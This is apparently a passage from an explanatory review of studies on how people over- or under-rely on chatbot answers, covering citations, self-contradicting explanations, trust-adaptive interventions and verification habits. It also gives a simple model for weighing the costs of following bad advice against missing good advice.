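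The sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so a chatbot that cites invented or irrelevant pages could gain the same credibility without giving people a way to catch its mistakes.

Contradictions in an explanation can reveal a mistake without any outside source. Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

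Kim and colleagues found these contradictions already present in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so the effect may partly reflect those three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a careless contradiction in its explanation. Pointing out contradictions would probably help more than colouring improbable words, since a contradiction guarantees that at least one statement is false. But it would have missed the other nine wrong answers, whose explanations were consistent.

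### Intervening only when trust is very high or low

A standing warning pushes everyone to rely less on the model, including people who already trust it too little. *Adjust for Trust* tests an alternative that varies with the user. Participants answered each of 30 questions first alone and then with the AI's advice. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

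Both high and low trust predicted mistakes. Doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore gave people reasons to believe the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons to doubt it when their trust was above 8. Most of their experiments used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, to help people with school science questions. There were 30 people in each group.

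| When trust was below 5 or above 8 | No intervention | Explanations chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice refused, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Bad advice followed, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Both error rates added together, low and high trust combined | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The difference between the percentages of good and bad advice followed equals 100 minus the sum of the two error rates. This difference rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points, and accuracy rose too. In the experiments with the simulated AI, showing the same kinds of explanation all the time helped less and sometimes did harm, so the benefit seems to depend on when explanations are shown as well as what they say.

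These comparisons include only moments when trust was very high or low. An intervention can change trust on later questions, so the moments compared may differ between the groups. The combined accuracy over all 30 questions is a safer measure, and it also improved in the simulated experiments that tested both kinds of explanation together.

The method would be hard to use in an ordinary chatbot. It requires people to report their trust, which participants based on being told after every question whether the AI had been right. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions instead, but their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with what people reported. They also note that high trust may not need correcting when an AI is much more accurate than its user.

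### Who checks, and which answers

A prompt to verify would improve judgement more if people checked wrong answers more often than right ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found no sign that people do this. They gave 199 participants six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was right half the time, and let them search the web or consult other AI tools. With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

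Of these participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none, so most either always checked this way or never did. The chatbot's correctness had no detectable effect on whether they opened a web page (p = .92) or another AI tool (p = .59). Participants with more trust in chatbots checked less often in both ways. They were also more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right, and less likely when it was wrong.

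Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so participants' experience with the chatbot may have influenced it. The recorded behaviour still suggests that people followed a habit instead of reacting to each answer.

Participants checked the web more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But this belief made them disagree with right answers as well as wrong ones, as a general warning would. A friendly style, with emojis and emotional words, seems to have had the opposite effect. It significantly raised agreement with wrong answers (p = .030), and the estimated increase for right answers was about as large but just short of significance (p = .057).

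Checking also did not reliably lead people to the right answer. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, while those who consulted more AI tools were. The researchers had chosen questions for which search results were often misleading, so the web may be more useful for other questions. People who knew more about chatbots were better at avoiding wrong answers and not significantly worse at accepting right ones. Knowledge of chatbots was thus more closely linked than trust to telling right answers from wrong ones, but the experiment did not assign people different levels of knowledge, so other differences between them may explain the result.

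### When less reliance is the right aim

Counting right decisions treats following wrong advice and ignoring good advice as equally bad. *Adjust for Trust* describes a company that makes an AI assistant for doctors and worries more about liability for wrong advice they follow than about good advice they ignore. Such a company might reasonably accept some underreliance. Bo and colleagues likewise argue that designers should decide which error to prioritise based on how people will use the model. They mention medicine and law, where following a wrong answer can cause severe harm, and education, where even following a right answer can leave a student with weaker skills.

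To include this in the calculation, let w be how many times worse it is to follow bad advice than to miss good advice. The break-even point becomes

share of bad advice = loss / (loss + w × gain)

| Following bad advice, compared with missing good advice | Break-even for highlighting | Break-even for withheld answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 61% | 46% |
| Equally bad | 44% | 30% |
| 3 times as bad | 21% | 12% |
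| 10 times as bad | 7% | 4% |

These figures are based on the logic-task rates and are just as uncertain. If following bad advice is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, highlighting is worthwhile even when only 8% of disagreements involve bad advice. Caution can therefore be worthwhile even when the model is quite accurate. In the earlier example of a model that is right 95% of the time, following bad advice would have to be about 11 times as bad as rejecting good advice for highlighting to be worthwhile, and about 6 times as bad for withholding the answer to be worthwhile.

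The value of w depends on how much worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject correct advice, not on the stakes of the task alone. If a chatbot recommends deleting a folder, a user who wrongly refuses can still delete it tomorrow, but one who wrongly agrees may lose the files, so w is large. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may harm the patient as much as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis, so w may be close to 1 even though the stakes are high. The value of w can also differ between the company, which is liable for bad advice, and the patient, who suffers from either mistake.

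When bad advice is harmful enough, it can also make sense to ignore the model entirely. At the published rates, if following bad advice is ten times as bad as missing good advice, highlighting is the best option only when bad advice makes up between about 7% and 12% of disagreements. Below that range people do better with plain advice, and above it they do better without the model. An intervention that improved judgement would be useful over a much wider range, because people would give up less good advice to avoid the bad.
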